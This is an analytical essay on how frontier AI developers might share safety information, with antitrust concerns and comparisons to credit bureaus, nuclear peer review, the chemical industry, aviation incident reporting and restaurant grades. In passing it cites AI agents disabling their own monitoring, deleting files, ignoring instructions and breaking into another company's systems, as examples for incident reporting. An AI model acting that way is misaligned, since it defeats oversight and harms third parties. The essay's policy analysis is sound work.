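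On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They point to 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed his proposals. The subscribers accept that AI may pose safety risks, as The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes, but say this doesn't make the agreement lawful. They will have to show that there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

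### How an intermediary helps

Suppose four developers each want to know whether the others test for at least six weeks. If they exchange test schedules, each learns roughly when the others will launch. They could instead send the schedules to an independent reviewer, who would wait until all four had launched before reporting whether they had all tested for at least six weeks. The developers would then learn what they wanted to know and little else. The legal risk would rise again if they agreed not to launch before completing six weeks of testing. It would be safer for each developer to set its own minimum, or for a law to set one for all developers.

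An exchange of information between competitors can be illegal even if it goes through a third party. In July 2026, for example, a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. The hotels allegedly gave the software private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and mostly followed its recommendations. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025.

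Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) interprets both decisions as depending on whether the software pools competitors' private data. The Legal 500 more cautiously notes that the allegations and arguments differed and that courts' treatment of such claims remains uncertain.

A reviewer like METR collects private data from competitors, so it might not pass Mayer Brown's test. But METR assessed a safety risk and didn't advise the companies on prices. A reviewer can also reduce its legal risk by never sharing one company's plans with another and by leaving each to make its own decisions. A reviewer who told every developer that the others would wait until March would be in a much weaker legal position.

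### Proposals for legal clearance

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

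Antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use it to keep out new ones. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

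Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. A court could reject the same defense from developers who agree to a joint pause.

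The main proposals differ in whom they protect companies from.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the law on joint research ventures | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss | The law excludes agreements to restrict output unless Congress amends it |
| Copy the 2015 exemption for cybersecurity | Protect exchanges of defined safety information | It might not cover a pause |
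| Issue new guidelines from the competition authorities | Explain which forms of cooperation they would accept | Customers and states could still sue |
| Use the Justice Department's business reviews | Give an opinion on one specific plan | Customers and states could still sue |

The limit on damages could matter a great deal because successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases normally receive three times their loss. An agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million. Felstead would also let the law on joint ventures cover a pause that is temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

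Guidance would be quicker. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities published a statement saying that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance in September, and that Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of antitrust, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Such guidance would probably be enough for warnings about jailbreaks and for a joint review like METR's. A coordinated slowdown needs firmer protection, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and private plaintiffs can sue before the authorities act, as the September lawsuit shows.

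### Developers that don't join

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were part of the Forum's agreement in May, and the same four took part in METR's report. The other five, including xAI and DeepSeek, had the lowest scores, averaging 0.64 out of 4.3 compared with 2.07 for the four. The scores partly reflect openness, so they don't prove that the five companies' models are more dangerous, but they do suggest that outsiders know least about the companies that took part in neither effort.

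One outsider can undo much of the trust that members build. Suppose a single rushing rival is enough to ruin a developer's sales, so the developer, as in the assurance game described earlier, will be careful only if it is at least two-thirds confident that all its rivals are careful too. If it has three rivals and reviews make it 95% confident in each, the chance that all three are careful is about 86%. Adding a fourth rival that nobody has reviewed, with a 50% chance of being careful, lowers the chance that all of them are careful to about 43%. The developer would need to be about 78% confident in the outsider to be careful itself. An outsider whose models were a year behind would matter less, because it couldn't take as many customers.

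Members could offer outsiders something they want, such as early warning of new attacks. Shared pools often use a reciprocity rule, under which a member receives only the kind of information it contributes. This discourages free-riding, but it would also leave an outsider's customers exposed to attacks that members had already learned to block, since attackers can move on from protected models to unprotected ones.

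Excluding competitors may also create legal trouble. If the largest developers write a safety standard together and smaller ones can't afford to meet it, or aren't allowed to help write it, the standard could become the moat that Ferguson warned about. The Frontier Model Forum says it is working to include other AI companies. Admitting all developers on equal terms would address part of the antitrust concern, but this would be harder to arrange for the Chinese developers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists export controls and trade secrets among the legal risks of agreements between AI companies to slow development, and both could restrict what American members share abroad.

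Developers can test some of a rival's models without its cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI did most of their 2025 tests of each other's models through interfaces open to any paying customer, and anyone can download and study the weights of DeepSeek's open models. But such tests don't show how a company monitors the agents it runs internally, and only the company can give a reviewer access to its monitoring records.

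## Comparison with credit reporting

Banks compete for borrowers, and a bank's records of who repays are among its most valuable secrets. Yet in many countries rival banks give these records to a credit bureau, which combines them and sells the banks reports on borrowers. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) reports that fewer than a fifth of the countries surveyed had a private bureau before 1950, and more than 60% had one by about 2000. AI developers so far share much less, mostly warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

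### How a credit bureau works

Suppose a woman in the United States borrows $10,000 from a bank, misses two payments and later applies to another lender for a car loan.

1. The bank regularly sends the bureau her balance and payment record.
2. The bureau matches this with records about her from other lenders, courts and public registers, and puts them in one file.
3. The second lender buys a report on her. It may also buy a credit score, which uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely she is to repay.
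4. If the lender refuses her because of the report, it has to tell her. She can then get a free copy and dispute anything false.
5. The bureau has to investigate the dispute, usually by asking the bank that supplied the entry.

The last two steps are duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that the FTC described in testimony to the Senate.

Every lender would like to read its rivals' records while keeping its own private. Credit bureaus prevent this with the reciprocity rule, which lets a member see only the kind of information it contributes. A lender that sends late or false records risks a fine or expulsion, which would end its access to everyone's files.

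The simplest credit bureaus keep a blacklist of people who failed to repay. Others add each borrower's total debts, and the most detailed add facts such as income and job history. Some central banks also run public credit registers, which lenders must join. These cover every loan above a certain size but usually give less detail than a private bureau.

Matching records is harder for companies than for people. The Italian group Ferruzzi ran into financial distress in 1993 with debts of almost $20 billion, spread over nearly 300 companies in several countries. According to Jappelli and Pagano, it could borrow so much partly because lenders lacked complete information about its debts.

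Bureaus also have to decide how long to keep a record of a default. Borrowers gain little by repaying late if the record is permanent, but it won't deter them from defaulting if it is deleted at once. Belgium's public register deletes a late payment one year after the borrower catches up and a default two years after repayment, and it keeps no record for more than ten years.

### Why competing lenders share

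A lender that joins a credit bureau learns which applicants are bad risks, but its rivals learn which of its customers are good ones. Suppose joining helps a lender avoid 10 bad loans that would have cost it 50 each, saving it 500. Its 200 good customers earn it 5 each. If rivals use the shared records to win 30% of them, the lender loses 300 but is still 200 better off, so it joins. If they win 60%, it loses 600 and is better off staying out.

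*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models how lenders choose whether to share information about borrowers. In the model, lenders have more reason to share when borrowers move often, because more applicants have a history that only another lender knows. They have less reason to share when they fear new competitors entering the market. Countries where people move more often, such as the United States and Australia, do tend to have more credit reporting.

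Sharing can also make borrowers more reliable. A business has less reason to work hard if it expects its bank to raise its interest rate once it can't borrow elsewhere. Padilla and Pagano (1997) showed in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives* that a bank can solve this problem by committing to share its records. The bank earns less from each customer later, because rivals can make offers too, but it earns more now because its customers work harder and more of them repay.

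In a later model, the same economists found that lenders can weaken borrowers' discipline by sharing too much information. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) assumes that able borrowers can reduce their risk of default through effort, while the rest always default. Suppose 80 out of 100 borrowers are able, and a tenth of them default despite their effort. Lenders then see 28 defaults, eight by able borrowers and 20 by the others. If lenders share only the defaults, anyone who defaults looks 71% likely to be a bad risk, so able borrowers try hard to avoid it. If lenders also share who is able, those eight keep their good terms despite the default, so able borrowers have less reason to make the effort.

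Jappelli and Pagano give two examples of how strong this discipline can be. In Brazil, a large market in postdated cheques worked without collateral, guarantees or legal penalties, because lenders shared a blacklist of people whose cheques had bounced. Department stores in Chile found that reporting an unpaid debt to the main credit bureau was a very effective way to collect it, because a customer who still didn't pay would lose credit at every store.

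### How an American bureau grew

PayNet, which opened in 2001, collects records of the loans and leases that small American businesses use to finance equipment such as trucks and copiers. Before that, lenders in this market often didn't know whether an applicant had repaid similar loans. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) uses the files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers to study when 218 lenders joined PayNet.

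PayNet makes cheating difficult. New members must provide their past records as well as current and future ones. PayNet collects the data directly from lenders' computers, audits it, and compares it with other members' records and with the public filings that lenders make to secure their claims on equipment. It expels members that misreport. It also hides which lender made each loan and prevents members from downloading files in bulk, so nobody can join, copy everything and leave.

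The first members had to share their records without knowing what they would get back. Wells Fargo, one of the large banks that supported the project, said that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined in the first two years. They tended to be large lenders that relied on statistical models, and their customers already switched lenders often, so they had less to lose by sharing.

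Lenders that stayed out of PayNet then began to lose customers. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the chance that the borrower would leave a non-member in a given quarter rose by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 3%. When PayNet's membership doubled in a non-member's markets, the lender's market share tended to fall by about an eighth, and more of its remaining borrowers tended to pay late. Non-members joined sooner as membership grew.

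The lender that stayed out in the earlier example could face the same pressure. Suppose its rivals form a bureau, and it loses 25% of its good customers because members can see how reliably these customers repay their other loans. Staying out costs it 250, while joining would leave it 100 worse off than before the bureau existed, so it joins.

Liberti and colleagues have good evidence on when lenders joined PayNet, but less on whether a voluntary bureau eventually attracts everyone, because their data include only lenders that joined by 2014. Two of the ten largest lenders in the market had not joined by then. PayNet was useful without them, but an AI pool without two of the leading developers would miss a large part of the danger.

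### Ratings that banks changed before sharing them

Lenders also share opinions, which are easier to manipulate than payment records. In Argentina, banks had to give the central bank a rating for every borrower, from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). Ratings of 3 or worse depended mostly on late payments, but banks could use their own judgement to choose between 1 and 2. The choice mattered, because 21% of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6% of those rated 1.

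Until 1998, other lenders could see these two ratings only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total. That April, the central bank announced that from July it would also share the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2016), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, examined the months in between, when banks knew that rivals would soon see their ratings but couldn't yet see their rivals' ratings. They compared borrowers who owed $150,000–200,000 with similar ones who owed $200,000–250,000, whose ratings were already visible.

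Among borrowers with only one bank, 3.5% of the smaller group moved down from 1 to 2, compared with about 0.25% of the larger group. Local banks were responsible for this, probably because they knew most about their customers and wanted to hide the good ones from rivals. Among borrowers with several banks, 2.9% of the smaller group moved up from 2 to 1, apparently because their banks feared that a bad rating would make the other lenders demand repayment.

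These percentages represent few borrowers, since the smaller group had only 389 and 3.5% of any part of it is at most 14. The difference in downgrades was also only weakly significant in the simple comparison. But the ratings moved in opposite directions for the two kinds of borrower, as the theory predicts, and a general change in the economy would be unlikely to cause that. The central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month, though it would have struggled to prove that a particular rating of 2 should have been a 1.

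An AI pool that collected developers' ratings of their own risks would invite the same behaviour. A developer can defend almost any choice between "low" and "moderate" risk and, unlike a bank rating a good customer, would nearly always want the better rating. Dates, incident counts and hours of testing are safer to collect because a reviewer can check them against the developer's records.

### Errors in consumer files

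Even factual records contain many mistakes. Claims Journal (2013) describes a study that the FTC sent to Congress in 2012, in which 1,001 people checked 2,968 of their own credit reports. They disputed any errors that could affect their credit standing, and the FTC compared their old reports and scores with the new ones.

According to Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013), 26% of participants in an FTC study found a mistake in at least one report and 21% got a report changed. For about 5%, their score changed enough to affect how risky a lender would consider them. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, replied that other studies had found lower error rates. The study could also have missed some errors, because people are less likely to notice or dispute a mistake that makes them look better.

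The right to dispute an entry helps only if someone investigates properly. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigns for borrowers, says the credit bureaus automatically accept whatever the lender tells them. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, received about 3.9 million complaints about the three big bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025 (CFPB, 2025). The National Consumer Law Center reports 5 million in 2025 alone. Complaints aren't proven errors, and one person can file several, so these totals aren't evidence that credit files have become less accurate.

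The bureaus' response to complaints also seems to depend on pressure from the regulator. ProPublica found that TransUnion and Experian sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in the customer's favour after the CFPB lost much of its power. By October 2025, TransUnion was doing so about half as often as before. The timing could be a coincidence, but the decline is a reason not to rely on dispute rights without an active regulator.

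### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, unlike credit bureaus, publish grades for companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. The borrower usually pays for its own grade, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. Giannetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that this conflict of interest, together with competition between agencies, can make the grades too generous. Borrowers can shop around for a lenient agency, just as developers could for a lenient reviewer.

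A credit bureau earns much of its money from lenders, who lose money if a report understates a borrower's risk. They lose much less if an error makes them refuse a good applicant, and the applicant can't choose a different bureau. In both bond rating and credit reporting, the errors that persist tend to harm people who aren't paying for the assessment: bond investors, and borrowers with mistakes in their files.

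If developers paid for an AI bureau, it would resemble a rating agency, with the added problem that developers would supply most of the records about themselves. Buyers and insurers would be better customers because they lose money when a developer hides a danger. A bureau funded by buyers and insurers might be too harsh on developers instead, so developers would need the right to dispute its entries.

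A bureau can charge for its reports only if they stay private. Rating agencies originally sold their grades to investors, who had little reason to pay once they could learn a grade from someone else. An AI disaster could harm people who don't buy the reports, so a bureau's reports could supplement public safety disclosures but shouldn't replace them.

### Developers report on themselves

The table compares the main parts of credit reporting with their closest equivalents in AI.

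| Credit reporting | Closest equivalent in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders report on borrowers | Developers report on themselves | A developer benefits from leaving out bad news |
| A missed payment | A safety incident or failed test | Developers define these differently and may not notice them |
| Lenders draw reports | Rivals, buyers and insurers draw reports | Some of them have few records to contribute |
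| A borrower disputes an entry | A developer disputes a reviewer's finding | A developer won't dispute an entry that flatters it |
| The bureau hides who supplied a record | The bureau hides which developer had an incident | Nobody can use the record to judge that developer |
| A score based on millions of loans | A safety score for each developer | There are few developers, and disasters are rare |

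The first and most important difference is that a bank reports its customers' missed payments, while a developer reports its own incidents. A customer has a reason to correct a false report, but if a developer leaves out an incident, nobody in the customer's position will complain.

Anonymity is much less useful in an AI pool than in credit reporting. PayNet can hide which lender supplied a record and still show which business failed to pay. In an AI pool, each company supplies records about itself, so hiding the supplier also hides which company the record is about.

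A closer copy of a credit bureau would collect records from a developer's customers. A bank that uses an AI agent sees how the agent behaves, just as a lender sees whether a borrower repays. The bank can report that the agent deleted files or ignored an instruction, whether or not the developer admits it. Victims who aren't customers could report too, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents broke in. Customers might hesitate to reveal their own mistakes, but under a reciprocity rule they could see how other customers' agents had behaved only if they contributed records themselves.

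A bureau that pooled reports from many companies would also have enough data to score ordinary failures. If 500 companies each used an agent for 10,000 tasks a month, and it did serious damage in one task out of 100,000, they would see about 50 cases a month between them. The bureau could use these cases to compare products, provided it knew how difficult the tasks were and how many each company had run, since five accidents in 10,000 tasks is a much worse record than five in 10 million.

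Customers can't supply useful numbers about catastrophes or about models that a developer uses only internally. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a major accident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance, and an insurer thinks a particular developer is equally likely to be either. After five years without an accident, the insurer should put the chance that the developer is careful at only about 70%. By then the developer will have replaced its models many times, so even this weak evidence may be about systems that nobody uses any more.

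Near misses are more common, but they are hard to compare across developers. A lender usually knows when a payment is late because the contract has a due date. A developer finds out that an agent tried to disable its monitoring only if some other safeguard catches it. A score that simply counted near misses would therefore penalise developers with better monitoring, as lawsuits based on a company's own incident reports can.

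### Rules that an AI bureau could borrow

Reciprocity is easy to copy, but it would put less pressure on AI developers than it did on lenders. Lenders outside PayNet lost customers because members could identify the best borrowers and make them offers. A developer outside an AI pool would miss warnings about attacks but might not lose any sales. Large buyers or insurers could create similar pressure by refusing to deal with developers that have no file, or insurers could charge those developers more.

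The reciprocity rule also doesn't reveal missing records. An AI bureau could take incident records directly from developers' monitoring systems, as PayNet takes loan records from lenders' computers. Reviewers could check that developers hadn't switched off the monitoring or left some agents out of it.

Common formats would make records easier to compare and check. Jappelli and Pagano describe how the seven European countries with public credit registers struggled to link them because each had its own rules on which loans to include, what to record and who could see it. They add that countries starting later can avoid this by designing compatible registers. AI reporting is at that early stage now, though California and New York have already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A common form might require the exact model version, what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, how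 the developer found out, and how many similar tasks ended safely. To avoid Ferruzzi's problem, each file should cover a developer's affiliates and internal models as well as its products.

Dispute rights could protect developers from mistakes by customers, reviewers and rivals. A buyer that rejected a developer because of its file could be required to say so, as a lender is, and the developer could then ask for a correction. But an AI bureau couldn't settle disputes by asking whoever supplied the record, because if a customer claimed that a developer had left out an incident, the supplier would be the developer itself. An independent reviewer would need to examine the logs, and customers, rivals and employees would need to be able to challenge missing entries as well as false ones.

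A duty of accuracy should apply to both the bureau and its suppliers. The bureau would have to check records with reasonable care, and a developer would have to correct an entry once it learned of a mistake. Expulsion is a strong penalty for a lender that needs other lenders' files every day, but a developer might welcome it because its failures would no longer appear in new reports. The bureau would therefore have to keep an expelled developer's old entries and tell buyers why the developer was expelled, and serious deception would still need a legal penalty.

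Old entries should expire, but on different schedules. A flaw in a model matters less once the developer withdraws it, while a false statement to a reviewer is still evidence about the company after it releases a new model. Padilla and Pagano's later economic model also suggests keeping incident records separate from overall grades. If readers could dismiss an incident as bad luck because the developer had an excellent grade, the developer might worry less about having one.

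An AI bureau would also have to admit smaller competitors. Mexican banks formed a credit bureau with two foreign companies, and two attempts to start rival bureaus failed because the banks wouldn't supply them with data. Jappelli and Pagano warn that such a bureau can protect existing lenders, because a newcomer without access to the files can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. They recommend giving all actual and potential lenders access at nondiscriminatory prices. An AI bureau run by the largest developers could create a similar barrier if buyers demanded a file and the bureau refused to open one for a new company.

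Governments could make membership compulsory, as they often have where lenders didn't form a bureau themselves. This would bring in developers that have no commercial reason to join. But Giannetti and colleagues note that public registers seem to have improved lending less than private bureaus have, and argue that this may be partly because banks manipulated ratings. A compulsory register of AI incidents would need staff with the legal power to inspect developers' logs. Otherwise, the reports might omit the worst incidents even if every company filed one.

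## Comparison with nuclear, chemical, aviation and restaurant safety

Credit bureaus mainly protect lenders' money, but four other industries collect or publish information to prevent injuries, which is closer to what AI developers need. American nuclear operators inspect each other in private. Chemical companies wrote a common code and at first graded themselves on it. Pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, and restaurants in many cities display a hygiene grade in the window. All of these arrangements have operated for decades, but there is little good evidence that they prevent harm.

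### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations wasn't enough and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit every plant and judge it against standards stricter than the law requires. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months.

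INPO gives each plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the results with its members' chief executives. In 1991 its written reports went to its members and to an insurer the utilities jointly sponsored, but not to the public. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had to read the reports at the plant and couldn't keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make staff less candid, and that a utility worried about criticism would aim to meet legal requirements instead of exceeding them.

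INPO can't fine a plant or close it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh private reviews and the involvement of every utility's top executives. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

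Other utilities have money at stake too, because US law makes all reactor operators help pay for an accident that costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. According to an account of INPO published by the NRC, from when the institute had 27 members, the industry knew that any one utility's actions could affect them all. Suppose one of the 27 can save $10 million a year by cutting maintenance, and this adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost each utility $500 million. The extra risk costs that utility an average of $5 million a year, so it still saves money by making the cut. The other 26 together lose an average of $130 million a year, which gives them a strong reason to find out about the cut and object.

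If their objections fail, INPO can turn to the regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice taken its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

A confidential system can leave the public less informed. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One of these notices would have described relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. GAO recommended publishing such notices anyway.

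GAO found no sign that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut back one series of special inspections because INPO was doing similar work. Those inspections focused on how a plant's managers controlled its operations. The NRC conducted one in 1984 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which later lost its feedwater system after equipment failures and operator errors. The NRC then switched to inspections that follow one safety system from design to testing. AI reviewers who examine a developer's decision-making without testing its models could similarly miss technical faults.

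The most quoted evidence for INPO is that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. This measures electricity production more than safety, although a plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also pointed out that it had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and few members, who hardly competed with each other. INPO and the NRC still work alongside each other, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

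### The chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. According to King and Lenox, using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste.

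Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check the result. The association offered help to members that seemed slow, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, whether or not they belong to a trade association. They examined 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

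Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that membership made companies worse, but stronger evidence that it didn't make them better. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that had little to do with the programme.

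Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and the study didn't cover accidents or worker safety. But the results fit the worry that a code without outside checks can hide poor performance, because customers and regulators see that a company has signed and stop asking how it differs from other members. This helps the worst members most. A voluntary AI accord could have the same effect.

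The association later replaced the codes with a management system that outside auditors certify. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) had already quoted the industry responding to the research by pointing to a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report and gives his study some of the credit for improving Responsible Care.

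Two 2013 studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants, but membership seemed to cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Neither study can show what outside auditors added, because the pollution data end in 2001, before certification began, and the accident study didn't separate the effect of certification from that of membership. An auditor who certifies a management system mainly confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company can do both without polluting less.

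### Airline incident reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its clearance to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to describe their own mistakes and near misses. The FAA had first tried to collect such reports itself, but crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, which NASA cannot do. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove the names of the people and the airline.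 They then add many of the reports to a public database and send urgent warnings to those who can fix the problem.

In return, the author gets limited immunity. The FAA won't use the report as evidence against the person who wrote it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally, and has no other violation from the previous five years.

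NASA doesn't investigate whether crews' reports are true, and it warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. Suppose crews at one airline make 100 serious mistakes a year and report 80% of them, while crews at another make 300 and report 20%. The first airline produces 80 reports and the second 60, so the more dangerous airline looks safer. Readers couldn't make this comparison anyway, because NASA removes the airlines' names. To verify that a particular airline is safe, the FAA relies on its own inspections and on records that crews can't choose to withhold, such as data from flight recorders.

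Deaths on American airlines have fallen greatly since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed, and researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the reports. Safety data also prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing data showed 15,214 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

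An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could protect an engineer who reports that an agent switched off its own monitoring, and let rivals check whether their agents do the same. Removing the developer's name would provide less anonymity than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train such models and a few technical details might identify the one involved. Customers also could not use the system to check whether a particular developer's published incident list was complete.

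### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month Los Angeles County voted to require restaurants to display the results of their hygiene inspections. Inspectors had visited at random for years, usually about twice a year, but few customers saw the scores. From January 1998 each restaurant received a card with a letter grade after its next inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, and most of the others did so within a year.

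An early version of a 2003 paper by Jin and Leslie, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. The cards improved hygiene by nearly the same amount whether display was voluntary or compulsory, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

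Jin and Leslie realised that scores might have risen because inspectors had become more generous, so they checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which had fallen by about 20% compared with the rest of California. This became the best-known evidence that a simple public grade can improve safety. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the result in 61% of the adoption debates that researchers identified.

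In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found another explanation for the fall. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs, had spread through the south of the state in the mid-1990s and was ending just as the grades were introduced. Salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County in 1998, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, they found much the same "effect".

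They also found a flaw in the method. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Their equation assumed that these followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles, but the two were moving in opposite directions. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimated effect was close to zero.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that admissions had fallen compared with central and northern California, but found no significant fall compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

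Grades may still be useful despite the reanalysis. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues say that sounder methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, and they didn't re-examine the findings on scores and sales. But without the hospital result, it is harder to know whether higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason for doubt. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

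### How AI compares

The table sets these arrangements beside those for the most advanced AI models in late 2026.

| | What companies or staff disclose | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plants** | Records, operations and staff, to visiting teams | INPO, with separate NRC inspections | Other operators, a shared insurer and NRC inspectors | Peer pressure and higher premiums; the NRC can order a shutdown | Plants run more reliably; effect on accidents hard to isolate |
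| **Responsible Care before certification** | A yearly self-assessment | Nobody outside the company | The trade association | Offers of help | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| **Airline incident reports** | Crews' own mistakes | NASA reads reports but doesn't verify them | Anyone, without names | Limited immunity for the author | Useful warnings; effect on accidents hard to isolate |
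| **Restaurant grades** | The kitchen, at random inspections | Government inspectors | Anyone at the door | Lower sales | Higher scores; health effect disputed |
| **Advanced AI** | System cards, frameworks and incident reports, plus internal access for some reviewers | Mostly reviewers the developer has invited | The public, often after redactions | Bad publicity, lawsuits and, under some laws, fines | Reviews have exposed errors; effect on harm unmeasured |

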